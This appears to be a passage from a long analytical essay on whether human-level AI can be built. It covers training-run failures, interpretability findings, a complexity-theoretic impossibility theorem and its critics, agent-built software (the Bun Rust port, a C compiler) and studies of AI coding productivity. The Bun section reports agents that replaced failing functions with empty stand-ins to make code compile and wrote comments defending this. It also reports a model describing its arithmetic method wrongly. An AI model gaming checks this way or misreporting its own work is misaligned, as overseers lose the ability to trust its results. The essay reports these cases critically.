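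Meta published an unusually detailed log for the largest version of Llama 3, which it trained on 16,384 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, or roughly one every four hours. Midday heat also changed the training speed by 1–2%. Reflection's figures for Beam are a more recent comparison.

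| | Llama 3, 2024 | Beam, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16,384 | 6,144 |
| Period | 54 days | 21.9 days |
| Interruptions | 419 unexpected | 103 recoveries |
| Average time between interruptions | 3.1 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Chip-years per interruption | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Share of time that was productive | over 90% | 77% |

The two companies may count interruptions or productive time slightly differently, and Beam used a newer type of chip. Still, these figures show no sign that the problem is going away.

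When Beam's training stopped, it typically took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step. The run then needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed, and 19 times it crashed again before fully recovering. At 9.7 minutes each, the 103 restarts account for less than a day of the five days that weren't productive. The company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. Most of the rest must have gone on unusually long outages and on repeating work done since the last saved copy. Near the end, the engineers installed fixes they had accumulated, and the productive share of the time rose from 73% to 92%.

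ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built a system to automate such recoveries. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system kept a three-month run on 9,600 chips productive for up to 97% of the time. The system's main parts, which don't make a model more capable, come to about 40,000 lines of code, five times the length of nanochat.

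The same symptom often has different causes. In one month, ByteDance's largest jobs crashed 62 times because a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access. The engineers traced 41 of these crashes to their own code and 21 to the hardware or software it ran on. Sometimes a chip returns a wrong number without an error message. The mistake then spreads to every machine at the next update, and in one case finding the faulty machines took more than eight hours of testing.

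ByteDance therefore made it a principle to isolate a fault quickly before trying to explain it. The system may remove a whole group of eight machines from a run when only one or two are faulty, because leaving thousands of chips idle wastes more computing capacity than removing the good ones. This is a small example of running a system successfully without understanding why it fails.

It is also evidence on Lanier's complaint that software can't be both reliable and modifiable. ByteDance's engineers kept changing the training code while it ran. In two production runs, they restarted training 51 times to change code or data, and the system had to go back to an earlier version of the code 26 times. They saved less urgent changes for the next breakdown, since one was sure to come soon. By the end, the two runs were 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficient as at the start. The software did break, as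 Lanier would have expected, but in ways that delayed training by minutes.

### How many people it takes

The paper on ByteDance's recovery system has 35 authors. Meta credited more than 500 people with work on Llama 3. If each had worked on it full-time for two years, that would be about 1,000 person-years, a fifth of what OS/360 took. By that measure, building a large language model is well within what human teams can manage, which counts against premise 2 as well as premise 1.

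That comparison leaves out the people who designed the chips, wrote the libraries, and wrote the training text. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens are roughly 18 trillion words. A person who writes 1,000 words a day for 250 days a year would need about 70 million years to write that many. Some of the text is computer code, and some may be repeated or machine-generated, but even if only a tenth is original human writing, that tenth would have taken millions of person-years to write.

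So in a sense people did write the knowledge down by hand, as Lenat wanted. They wrote it for one another, without a formal language or a plan, and nobody had to keep it consistent. Training made this writing usable, which helps explain how a few hundred engineers got further than Cyc's team did in forty years. It also means the short program is only a small part of what these models needed.

### What people can read in the parameters

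In a 2017 essay, Karpathy compared training to compiling. The examples and the outline of the network are the source code, and the trained parameters are the finished program. The comparison fails for debugging. A programmer can usually trace a fault in a compiled program to a line of source code, much as Cyc's builders could find a faulty rule. Faults in a trained network are harder to trace because each parameter is the sum of small adjustments from an enormous number of documents, and any one answer depends on a great many parameters. Engineers usually correct a fault by adding examples and training again. Karpathy wrote that the resulting networks work well "but it's very hard to tell how". He expected people in many fields to face a choice between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

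Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parameters do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They replaced part of the model with a simplified copy made of "features", each of which tends to activate for a recognisable idea, and traced how the features influenced one another and the model's answer.

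The researchers asked the model, for example, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and, together with features for capitals, led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step was real and affected the answer.

In another example, the model added 36 and 59. One path through it estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. A model's account of its own method can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right.

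Each of these explanations covers a single answer. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It didn't explain how the model chooses which earlier tokens to draw on, and some of what they found could be true only of the simplified copy and not of the model itself. Knowing how the model answers one question about Texas also doesn't help much in predicting how it would behave in a situation nobody has tried.

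Finding recognisable features does not necessarily help with practical problems either. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tested whether similar features could help detect harmful intent in messages unlike those used to build the detector. A much simpler statistical method worked better, and the team gave this line of research a lower priority.

Companies therefore vouch for their models mainly by testing how they behave. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Its engineers had improved the second figure by applying the same safety training to a model five times as large, which reduced mistaken refusals by almost half. They did this without finding out why particular harmless requests failed. Dijkstra's remark about testing applies more strongly here than to the programs of 1972, because programmers could read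 those programs.

### Whether building requires understanding

Language models are strong evidence against Allen and Greaves's 2011 claim that building human-level AI requires a deep understanding of cognition. The models can do many tasks that people had thought would require such an understanding, even though their builders can explain only fragments of how the models do them.

These models still do some intellectual tasks worse than people, and understanding may be necessary for those tasks. But anyone who defends the premise on these grounds would have to explain why those tasks require understanding when conversation, translation and programming did not.

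A better defence is that the builders do understand training, which is important. Reflection measured how the loss falls as computing power grows, and the pattern held across a ten-thousand-fold range, so its engineers could plan an expensive run from cheap ones. This is real scientific knowledge that nobody had for language models in 2011. But it is knowledge of how to produce a model, much as a brewer may know the right temperature for a vat. The engineers can't even tell from a forecast of the loss which abilities the model will have.

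A weaker premise, that people must understand a system before they can vouch for it, is harder to dismiss. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they had good reason to trust it because so many patients had already taken it. Such evidence is reliable when new patients resemble earlier ones. A general AI would be useful largely because people could give it tasks unlike any it had done, and its record in testing would be a much weaker guide to how it would handle those tasks.

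## The theorem that learning human-level AI is intractable, and its critics

The main reply to premise 1 is that people can write a short program and produce the rest of the system by training. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a mathematical proof that this can't work in practice for human-level AI. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so they don't deny that a suitable program exists. But they claim that no method can find it from examples of human behaviour in a realistic amount of time, however good the examples are.

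### What "intractable" means

Suppose somebody wants to know whether some of the numbers in a list of *n* whole numbers add up to a given total. The obvious method is to try every selection. Each number is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ selections, and one more number on the list doubles the work. The table compares how long this method and one that takes *n*³ steps would run on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

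| *n* | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 millionths of a second | 1 thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 64 millionths of a second | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 0.2 thousandths of a second | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 thousandth of a second | 40 trillion years |

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Nobody has found such a method for the adding-up problem, but anyone can check a proposed selection with a few additions. Problems whose solutions are easy to check form the class NP, and problems that are easy to solve form the class P. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, which is easy to check but seems hard to solve. If P and NP were the same class, computers could also break the best encryption and automate mathematical proofs. Most computer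 scientists believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. The adding-up problem is NP-hard if a method must handle every possible list, but it is easy when each number is larger than all the smaller ones put together, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. It can then be solved by repeatedly subtracting the largest unused number that fits from the total, so that 21 becomes 16 + 4 + 1. A problem can therefore be hard in the worst case even though many cases of it are easy.

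### Dr Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can freely use any machine learning method, including those not yet invented. The data contain no errors, bias or irrelevant information.

The data consist of pairs, each with a situation *s* and something a person might do in it, *b*. Both are strings of binary digits, and *n* is the length of the situations. Dr Ingenia draws the pairs from a distribution *D*, which determines how often each pair comes up. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. The authors call the problem AI-by-Learning:

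- **Given:** a maximum program length *K*, and a way to draw samples from *D*.
- **Find:** with probability at least δ(*n*), a program *A* no longer than *K* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

In words, the program has to do something human-like slightly more often than a random guess would. δ and ε can be tiny, as long as each is at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d* once *n* is large. Suppose 4 of the 1,000 possible behaviours in any situation are human-like, so a random guess is right 0.4% of the time. If *n* is 100 and ε is 1/*n*², Dr Ingenia's program needs to be right only 0.41% of the time. The requirement is this weak because a proof that nobody can meet it also covers every stricter requirement.

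### The proof

The proof begins with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which isn't specifically about people. A source produces strings of *n* binary digits, and each string has a label of 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts every label, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which of these is true.

These possibilities are so different that telling them apart sounds easy. But suppose the labels come from a good cipher. Someone with the key could write a short program that predicts all of them, while to everybody else they would look like coin tosses. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, and van Rooij and colleagues take the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance from his proof. Their own argument goes like this:

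1. Suppose that some fast method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and let M learn from them.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples. Do this many times and keep the program that scores best.
4. If a perfect short program exists, M will almost certainly have found one that clearly beats chance. If none exists, nothing M finds can do so. The best score therefore reveals which possibility is true.
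5. M has now helped to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So M can't exist.

The repetition in step 3 allows the bar to be so low. If M succeeds in only 1% of runs, the probability that 500 runs all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Step 5 relies on the unproven assumption that NP contains problems no fast method can solve, even with random choices and a small chance of error. Computer scientists write this as NP ⊄ BPP, and most believe it. The assumption has to be slightly stronger than P ≠ NP because Hirahara's proof and the procedure above both use random choices.

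### From the theorem to decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it. They call such systems "decoys" and want psychologists to stop using them as models of human thought. They expect real engineers to face a harder problem than Dr Ingenia does, because real data are worse. They also extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. If engineers could model each ability separately and quickly fit the models together, they would have a fast method for the whole mind, which the theorem rules out.

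The paper also uses the theorem to dispute companies' claims that general AI is inevitable. It argues that supporting such a claim would require a procedure that provably finds a human-like program in a realistic time. Nobody has one, but engineers seldom have a guarantee of this kind. For example, nobody proved in advance that training would produce programs that can translate or hold a conversation.

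The theorem alone isn't enough to support the forecast about the next few decades. NP-hardness, together with the assumption in step 5, rules out polynomial time, but it doesn't establish that the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. It could grow like *n* to the power log₂ *n*, for example. For *n* = 100 that is about 2 × 10¹³ steps, which the computer in the table would finish in less than six hours. Showing that learning is infeasible at the size of situations people deal with would require an estimate of that size and of how fast the number of steps grows.

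### Arbitrary data and human data

The most damaging objection is to step 2. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that M was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but step 2 applies it to whatever strings and labels the hard problem contains. M could work on human behaviour and fail on those. For the proof to work, M has to learn from *every* distribution that a fast program can generate, and the appendix to the original paper does require M to work "regardless of the distribution". The theorem then shows that no fast method can learn all such distributions, which computer scientists had known in essence since the 1980s.

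Guerzhoy applies the argument to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The proof stays the same if the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels, so it would show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. Yet neural networks learned to do this well in 2012. He also gives a simpler example, learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This is certainly tractable, but the proof would show that it is intractable too.

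The same objection came up in an older LessWrong discussion. *Computation complexity of AGI design* conjectured that finding the most intelligent program of a given length takes exponential time. A commenter replied that much of the argument would also apply to object recognition and chess, which programs could already do, and asked what was special about the things humans do. The author also accepted that human-level AI might be feasible even if the time needed was exponential.

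Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real problem must be at least as hard as the one in their theorem, because the theorem assumes ideal conditions. This doesn't follow, because they also made their problem harder by requiring the method to work on every distribution. Learning one particular distribution may be easier than that, even without ideal conditions.

The theorem partly addresses this objection, since it covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy, who reports that van Rooij also stressed this restriction online, replies that it is too weak, because a fast program can also produce ciphers and gibberish that no person would write. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch journal of language and literature, reported a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification makes the theorem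 easier to defend, but engineers do make additional assumptions whenever they choose a type of network.

Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) still cited the theorem as showing that AI systems can't realistically scale up to human cognition.

### Whether a better proof is possible

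A proof about human behaviour would first need a mathematical description of it, which nobody has. The description would have to include a great deal of structure, since people playing chess nearly always make legal moves and people writing English mostly follow its grammar. This structure could make learning easy or leave it hard, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know which.

It would also have to account for a learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Averaged over all possible problems, no learner does better than any other, but a learner whose bias suits a particular problem can do far better on it. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in the frame. Perhaps nobody will find a bias that suits human behaviour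 as a whole, but the theorem gives no reason to think so. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that a particular case of an NP-hard problem may be solvable by using a regularity or an approximation. Only the point about regularities counts against the theorem, because the theorem already allows a very rough approximation, while step 2 assumes there may be no regularities that the learner can use.

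Defenders could instead argue that some human behaviour may be as hard to learn as a cipher, since people can follow ciphers and other complicated procedures with pen and paper. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory, so they write down the intermediate steps, and the procedure is easier to learn if the data include those steps. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody can learn to predict the result, but this failure isn't interesting because a general AI only needs to be able to use a cipher when given the key, not to guess other people's keys.

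Results about neural networks support pessimism better. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, prove, under an assumption similar to those used in cryptography, that learning even shallow networks is hard when the inputs follow a bell curve, so well-behaved inputs aren't enough to make learning easy. But this result too is about the hardest networks to learn, so it is compatible with the success of training on photographs and text. Researchers have struggled to derive limits on statistical learning from worst-case assumptions because statistical problems are about average cases, as Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*.

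Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language, so if producing such organisms is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This counts against the broad claim in the abstract of the 2024 paper that *creating* systems with human-level cognition is intractable. It is weaker against the theorem itself, because evolution had billions of years and did not learn to copy a particular mind from samples of human behaviour. The argument is also little help in estimating how long general AI would take to build, since a tractable process can still take far longer than engineers are prepared to wait.

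### What current models can show

No model's performance can refute the theorem, because a problem that is intractable in the worst case can still have any number of easy cases. Performance can only be evidence about whether learning human behaviour is one of the easy cases.

Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, but a trivial program can meet that standard as they define it. Suppose the situations are questions and the behaviours are strings of 100 characters. Almost all such strings are gibberish, so a person would almost never say a random one. A program that always answers "I don't know", padded with spaces, easily beats chance because people do give that reply to many questions. In the hard cases of Perfect-vs-Chance, no program can do this, because one that beat chance by always giving the same label would immediately reveal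 the answer. Human behaviour is therefore not one of the hard cases at this standard, and language models far exceed it. Defenders of the theorem could demand that a program be human-like nearly all the time, but they would then need a separate argument that this is hard to learn.

The authors also predict that rigorous tests will show AI systems behaving in qualitatively different ways from people. Some tests have found such differences, for example in how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers. But the authors say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough, and if that is always the explanation, no test could count against their prediction. The differences are not good evidence for the theorem, since a pocket calculator also does arithmetic differently from people. They matter if the goal is to model the human mind, but a general AI only has to be able to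 do the tasks, whether or not it does them as people do.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, distrust the test scores. They argue that training data often contain the test questions, that some tests have flaws, and that developers optimise their models for the tests. They also think general AI is impossible, but for a different reason: people are complex systems whose behaviour the models we can build do not capture. Their complaints about tests are a reason to doubt claims that a model has reached human level, but a poor reason to doubt that it beats chance, since anyone can check that by giving it a news report from that morning and asking about it.

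Some limits from complexity theory do hold in practice. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, observes that AI and other advances provide most of the good things that P = NP would bring, while encryption remains unbroken. This makes sense if learning depends on structure, because cipher designers try to leave none that an attacker could use. A complexity theorist who commented on an essay by Gwern accepted the standard objections to worst-case arguments but thought that many problems are hard in practice, possibly including very accurate prediction of chaotic systems. People can't do that either, so a general AI could fail at it and still do most of the intellectual tasks that people can.

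## AI agents that write software: the Bun port and the productivity studies

Compilers and chip-design programs left people to make nearly every decision about what to build. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task, can make some of those decisions. If a programmer reports a fault, an agent can read the program, choose a change, run the tests and try something else if they fail. Agents are therefore the best candidate so far for a tool exempt from Brooks's bound, because the bound applies only to tools that remove accidental complexity.

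In May 2026 one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate Bun, a large program he created, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Bun runs JavaScript outside web browsers, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He had reasons to present the project favourably, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of the company's models before its release. But he also reports many mistakes.

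### Why Bun needed a new language

Sumner had written Bun in Zig, which requires programmers to free memory once the program no longer needs it. JavaScript frees memory automatically, and mixing the two approaches creates many opportunities for mistakes. Freeing memory too early or twice can crash Bun, and forgetting to free it makes Bun use more and more memory. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects the mistakes that cause such crashes, and the language frees most memory automatically.

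Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite it by hand, with no time for bug fixes or new features. He says they would never have done it. Bun was stuck in much the way Lanier described, with old code that would take too much work to replace.

### How 64 agents divided the work

Sumner decided at the start to replace all the code at once, because a gradual change would need temporary code to connect the old and new parts. He also decided to keep Bun's structure, so that each Rust file closely matched a Zig file. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's model, how to express Zig's common patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents also drew up a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried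 the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

About 50 workflows, which handed out tasks to agents in a loop, did the rest. A typical round went like this:

1. One agent did a piece of work, such as translating a file.
2. Two other agents looked for reasons why the result was wrong. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the agent that made it.
3. A fourth agent applied the corrections.

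At peak, 64 agents worked in four copies of the code and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first. After the agents had sorted out which parts depended on which, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The workflow grouped these by part of the program and by file so that agents could fix them in parallel. Once the program ran, the agents worked through the failing tests in a similar way. Two days after the first full run on the test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

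Sixty-four people would form 2,016 pairs, and by Brooks's reasoning they could spend much of their time coordinating. These agents hardly needed to communicate, because the Zig program already determined how the parts fitted together.

### How Sumner checked the result

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions in the workflow instead of correcting the code himself. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the code ran commands that set aside or erased one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for all the parts to compile, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending these workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within a few hours the agents stopped doing this.

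The port added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading them all would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. Sumner read a lot of the new code alongside the old and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences, but he relied mainly on Bun's tests, which contain more than a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. He accepted the port once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with none skipped or deleted.

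Testing missed some bugs, as Dijkstra would have expected, and the team later found and fixed 19 that the port had introduced. In one case, a line that checked a result also added a file to a list. Zig always runs such a line, but the Rust version leaves it out of the finished program, so the file never reached the list. In another, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original number was 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

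However, Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy. About 4% of the Rust code is still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't make all its usual checks.

The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Three person-years come to 750 days, assuming 250 working days a year. Sumner supervised the port for 11 days, which is a 68-fold saving in human labour. That figure is generous because the three person-years are his own estimate, the team kept fixing and cleaning up the code after those 11 days, and people had spent years writing the tests.

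### From translating a program to designing one

The Zig program already defined nearly everything the Rust program should do. In Brooks's terms, people had already done most of the essential work, so the 68-fold saving is little evidence of how fast agents could design something new. The port is better evidence against Lanier's account of legacy code. A team with thorough tests can now replace code that it would once have had to keep.

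A few months earlier, Nicholas Carlini, another Anthropic employee, had given agents a job with no earlier version to copy. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile the Linux operating system for three families of processors. It passes 99% of the tests in most C compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access and no agent in charge. Each one claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name, and the system that stored the code stopped two agents from claiming the same task.

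Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the other feedback that the agents received. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. Linux caused particular trouble because it was one enormous test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. He had each agent compile a random selection of the Linux files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If Linux failed to run, the problem was in the files compiled with the new compiler, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling more of those files with GCC. In the simplest case, with one bad file among a thousand, halving the selection each time finds it in about ten rounds. Different selections led the agents to different bugs, so they could work in parallel again.

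The compiler was therefore new code, but its design was not entirely new. The agents had tests and a working compiler to compare theirs with, Carlini had specified some of the main features, and the model's training data presumably included many compilers. Backus's team needed 18 person-years for the first Fortran compiler partly because they had to invent many of the methods. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools. Lattner was generally impressed, but he thought that AI was automating implementation and so making design more important.

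Carlini's agents also reached a limit. Near the end, new features and fixes often broke parts that had worked, and he couldn't remove all the remaining flaws despite trying hard. The compiler produced slower programs than GCC does with all its optimisations switched off. But the limit was partly due to the model he used, Claude Opus 4.6. Its predecessor, released a few months earlier, could build a compiler, but not one that could handle large real projects.

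Both projects tested agents on designs that people could check against a working example. People who want to build general AI have many tests of separate abilities, but they have no finished general AI to compare theirs with.

### Trials with experienced programmers

Companies publicise their successes, so a few projects can't show how much agents help programmers in general. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run experiments to find out. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers had expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The tools have changed so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

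The follow-up began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original participants took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, but METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

Some programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer leaves out the long task, the experiment will show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which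 probably made people more selective. Participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

### A company that doubled its output

Using the records of a company that has tracked its programmers' work for years avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The officer chose to measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which somebody else usually reviews before the team merges it into the main version.

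The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of this growth may have had nothing to do with AI, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rose by 50% while the colleagues' rose by 10%, they would credit AI with multiplying the developer's output by 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36.

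By this method, He and colleagues estimate a gain of about 1.5-fold at the level of AI use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as the developer used it more. The size of the gain is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who hadn't yet started using AI, put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods underestimate the gain because AI use was rising so quickly across the company in early 2026.

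The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also made more than twice as many pull requests that added features. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools for its developers, so gains at other companies are probably smaller.

The gain was 44% in codebases created since 2022, but 12% in older ones, where it was not clearly different from zero. This fits Lanier's view of legacy code better than the Bun port does. However, the newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not be the main reason for the difference.

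### Why more code becomes only a few more releases

Pull requests are only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through to releases, the versions that projects publish for users. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the increases they measured 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each kind of tool. A commit is a bundle of changes that a programmer saves together.

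| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Excluding autonomous agents, AI raised commits by about 145% but releases by only 30%. The usual summary compares that 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity, which slightly overstates the gap because the 180% includes autonomous agents.

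Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two go together in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames are useless without extra wheels. They estimate 0.25, which is close to that. If *X* is the amount arriving from the previous stage and *E* is the human effort at this one, both set to 1 before AI, the standard form of the model gives:

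output = (0.75*X*⁻³ + 0.25*E*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied the number of lines of code by 3.28. With human effort unchanged, the formula gives a 54% increase in files, and repeating it for each later stage gives a 9% increase in releases. The measured increases were 51% and 10%. Under the formula, even unlimited code would raise files by only 59% and releases by about 9%. The formula is a version of Brooks's argument that the work people still have to do limits the gain from automating the rest.

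The good fit isn't strong evidence for the model, because the researchers chose its two constants to match these figures. The model does much worse for interactive agents, which raised the number of files by 187%, far above the 59% ceiling. The researchers take this to mean that agents also do some of the work at later stages. If so, the ceiling rises as agents take over more of those stages.

A smaller increase in releases could also have more ordinary causes. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, which inflates the line count but doesn't easily explain the drop from commits to releases. A project that publishes a new version every month may put twice as many features into each one. Demirer and colleagues also see some of the same weakening from stage to stage with tools that don't use AI, although the effects are much smaller.

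Their data from app stores suggest that finding users is another obstacle. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings went from 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good, or people have only so much time to look for new ones. Faster review by programmers wouldn't fix either problem.

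### Whether human review is the limit

Demirer and colleagues infer that people are the bottleneck, but they don't measure how long anyone spends on review. A study by He and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. The number of pull requests at their company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable ones without the label.

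The company dealt with the growing queue mostly by letting AI review the code. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The next table applies the company's percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
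| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. If human review had been a hard limit, the company couldn't have merged so much more code. Human review limited how much of the code people could vouch for, and the company chose to merge more than that. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure misses security holes and design problems that take years to cause trouble.

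Open-source projects show even less sign that code is waiting for reviewers. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. They were also merged faster than other pull requests. Strangely, AI-assisted pull requests from people with little or no previous stake in the code were merged faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

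*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports less alarming results. It covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. By the end of the period studied, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of those without traces, the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for pull requests with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower.

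This gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so a small number of very productive people probably account for most of it. The review rate fell below 30% for a group that the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, so some of them already worked with little review.

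Reviewers in these organisations also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not the code showed signs of AI. Perhaps they were reading less carefully, or the code had become longer without becoming more complicated.

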